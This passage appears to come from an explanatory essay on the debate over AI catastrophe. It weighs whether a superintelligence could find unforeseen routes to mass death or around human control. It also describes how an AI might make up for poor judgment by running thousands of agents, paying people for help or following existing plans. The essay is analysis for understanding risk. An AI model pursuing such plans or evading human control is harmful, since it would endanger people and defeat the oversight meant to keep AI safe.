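The remaining disagreement is about plans nobody has thought of. Doomers argue that a superintelligence would find a way around the known obstacles even if people can't say how, just as a chess beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win without predicting the moves. The beginner can predict this because chess has fixed rules and grandmasters have a record of winning, but nobody knows whether there is an easy route to mass death that people have missed. Marcus can reasonably ask to see such a route before believing one exists, but people's failure to find one is weaker evidence about what a much more intelligent planner could find than about what a human could.

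### What would change each side's mind

A change of mind on this point would probably alter more conclusions than one on any other. The AI Futures Project accepts that human control might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable, and people such as Hubinger would then lose most of their case. Narayanan and Kapoor have named strong AGI within a decade as their crux, so this is close to a double crux, a point that would change minds on both sides. It wouldn't persuade everyone, because Pinker and Marcus would still ask how a superintelligence would get its experiments done and kill everyone. It also wouldn't settle the danger from people who use AI to do harm, since they can supply the judgment that today's agents lack.

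An AI can partly compensate for poor judgment. It can run thousands of agents on any part of a plan that software can check, pay for help it can't get by persuasion, or follow a plan people have already worked out. These methods help least when a plan is new and there is no clear sign of whether it is working.

The weakness in judgment may not last. AI forecasters caught up with very good human ones within about a year, though many people had thought AI lacked the necessary feel for how the world works. Progress on open-ended research has been slower, but the evidence so far comes from two papers that tested models that are no longer the best. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models, and Narayanan and Kapoor would like people who disagree with them to join the core team.
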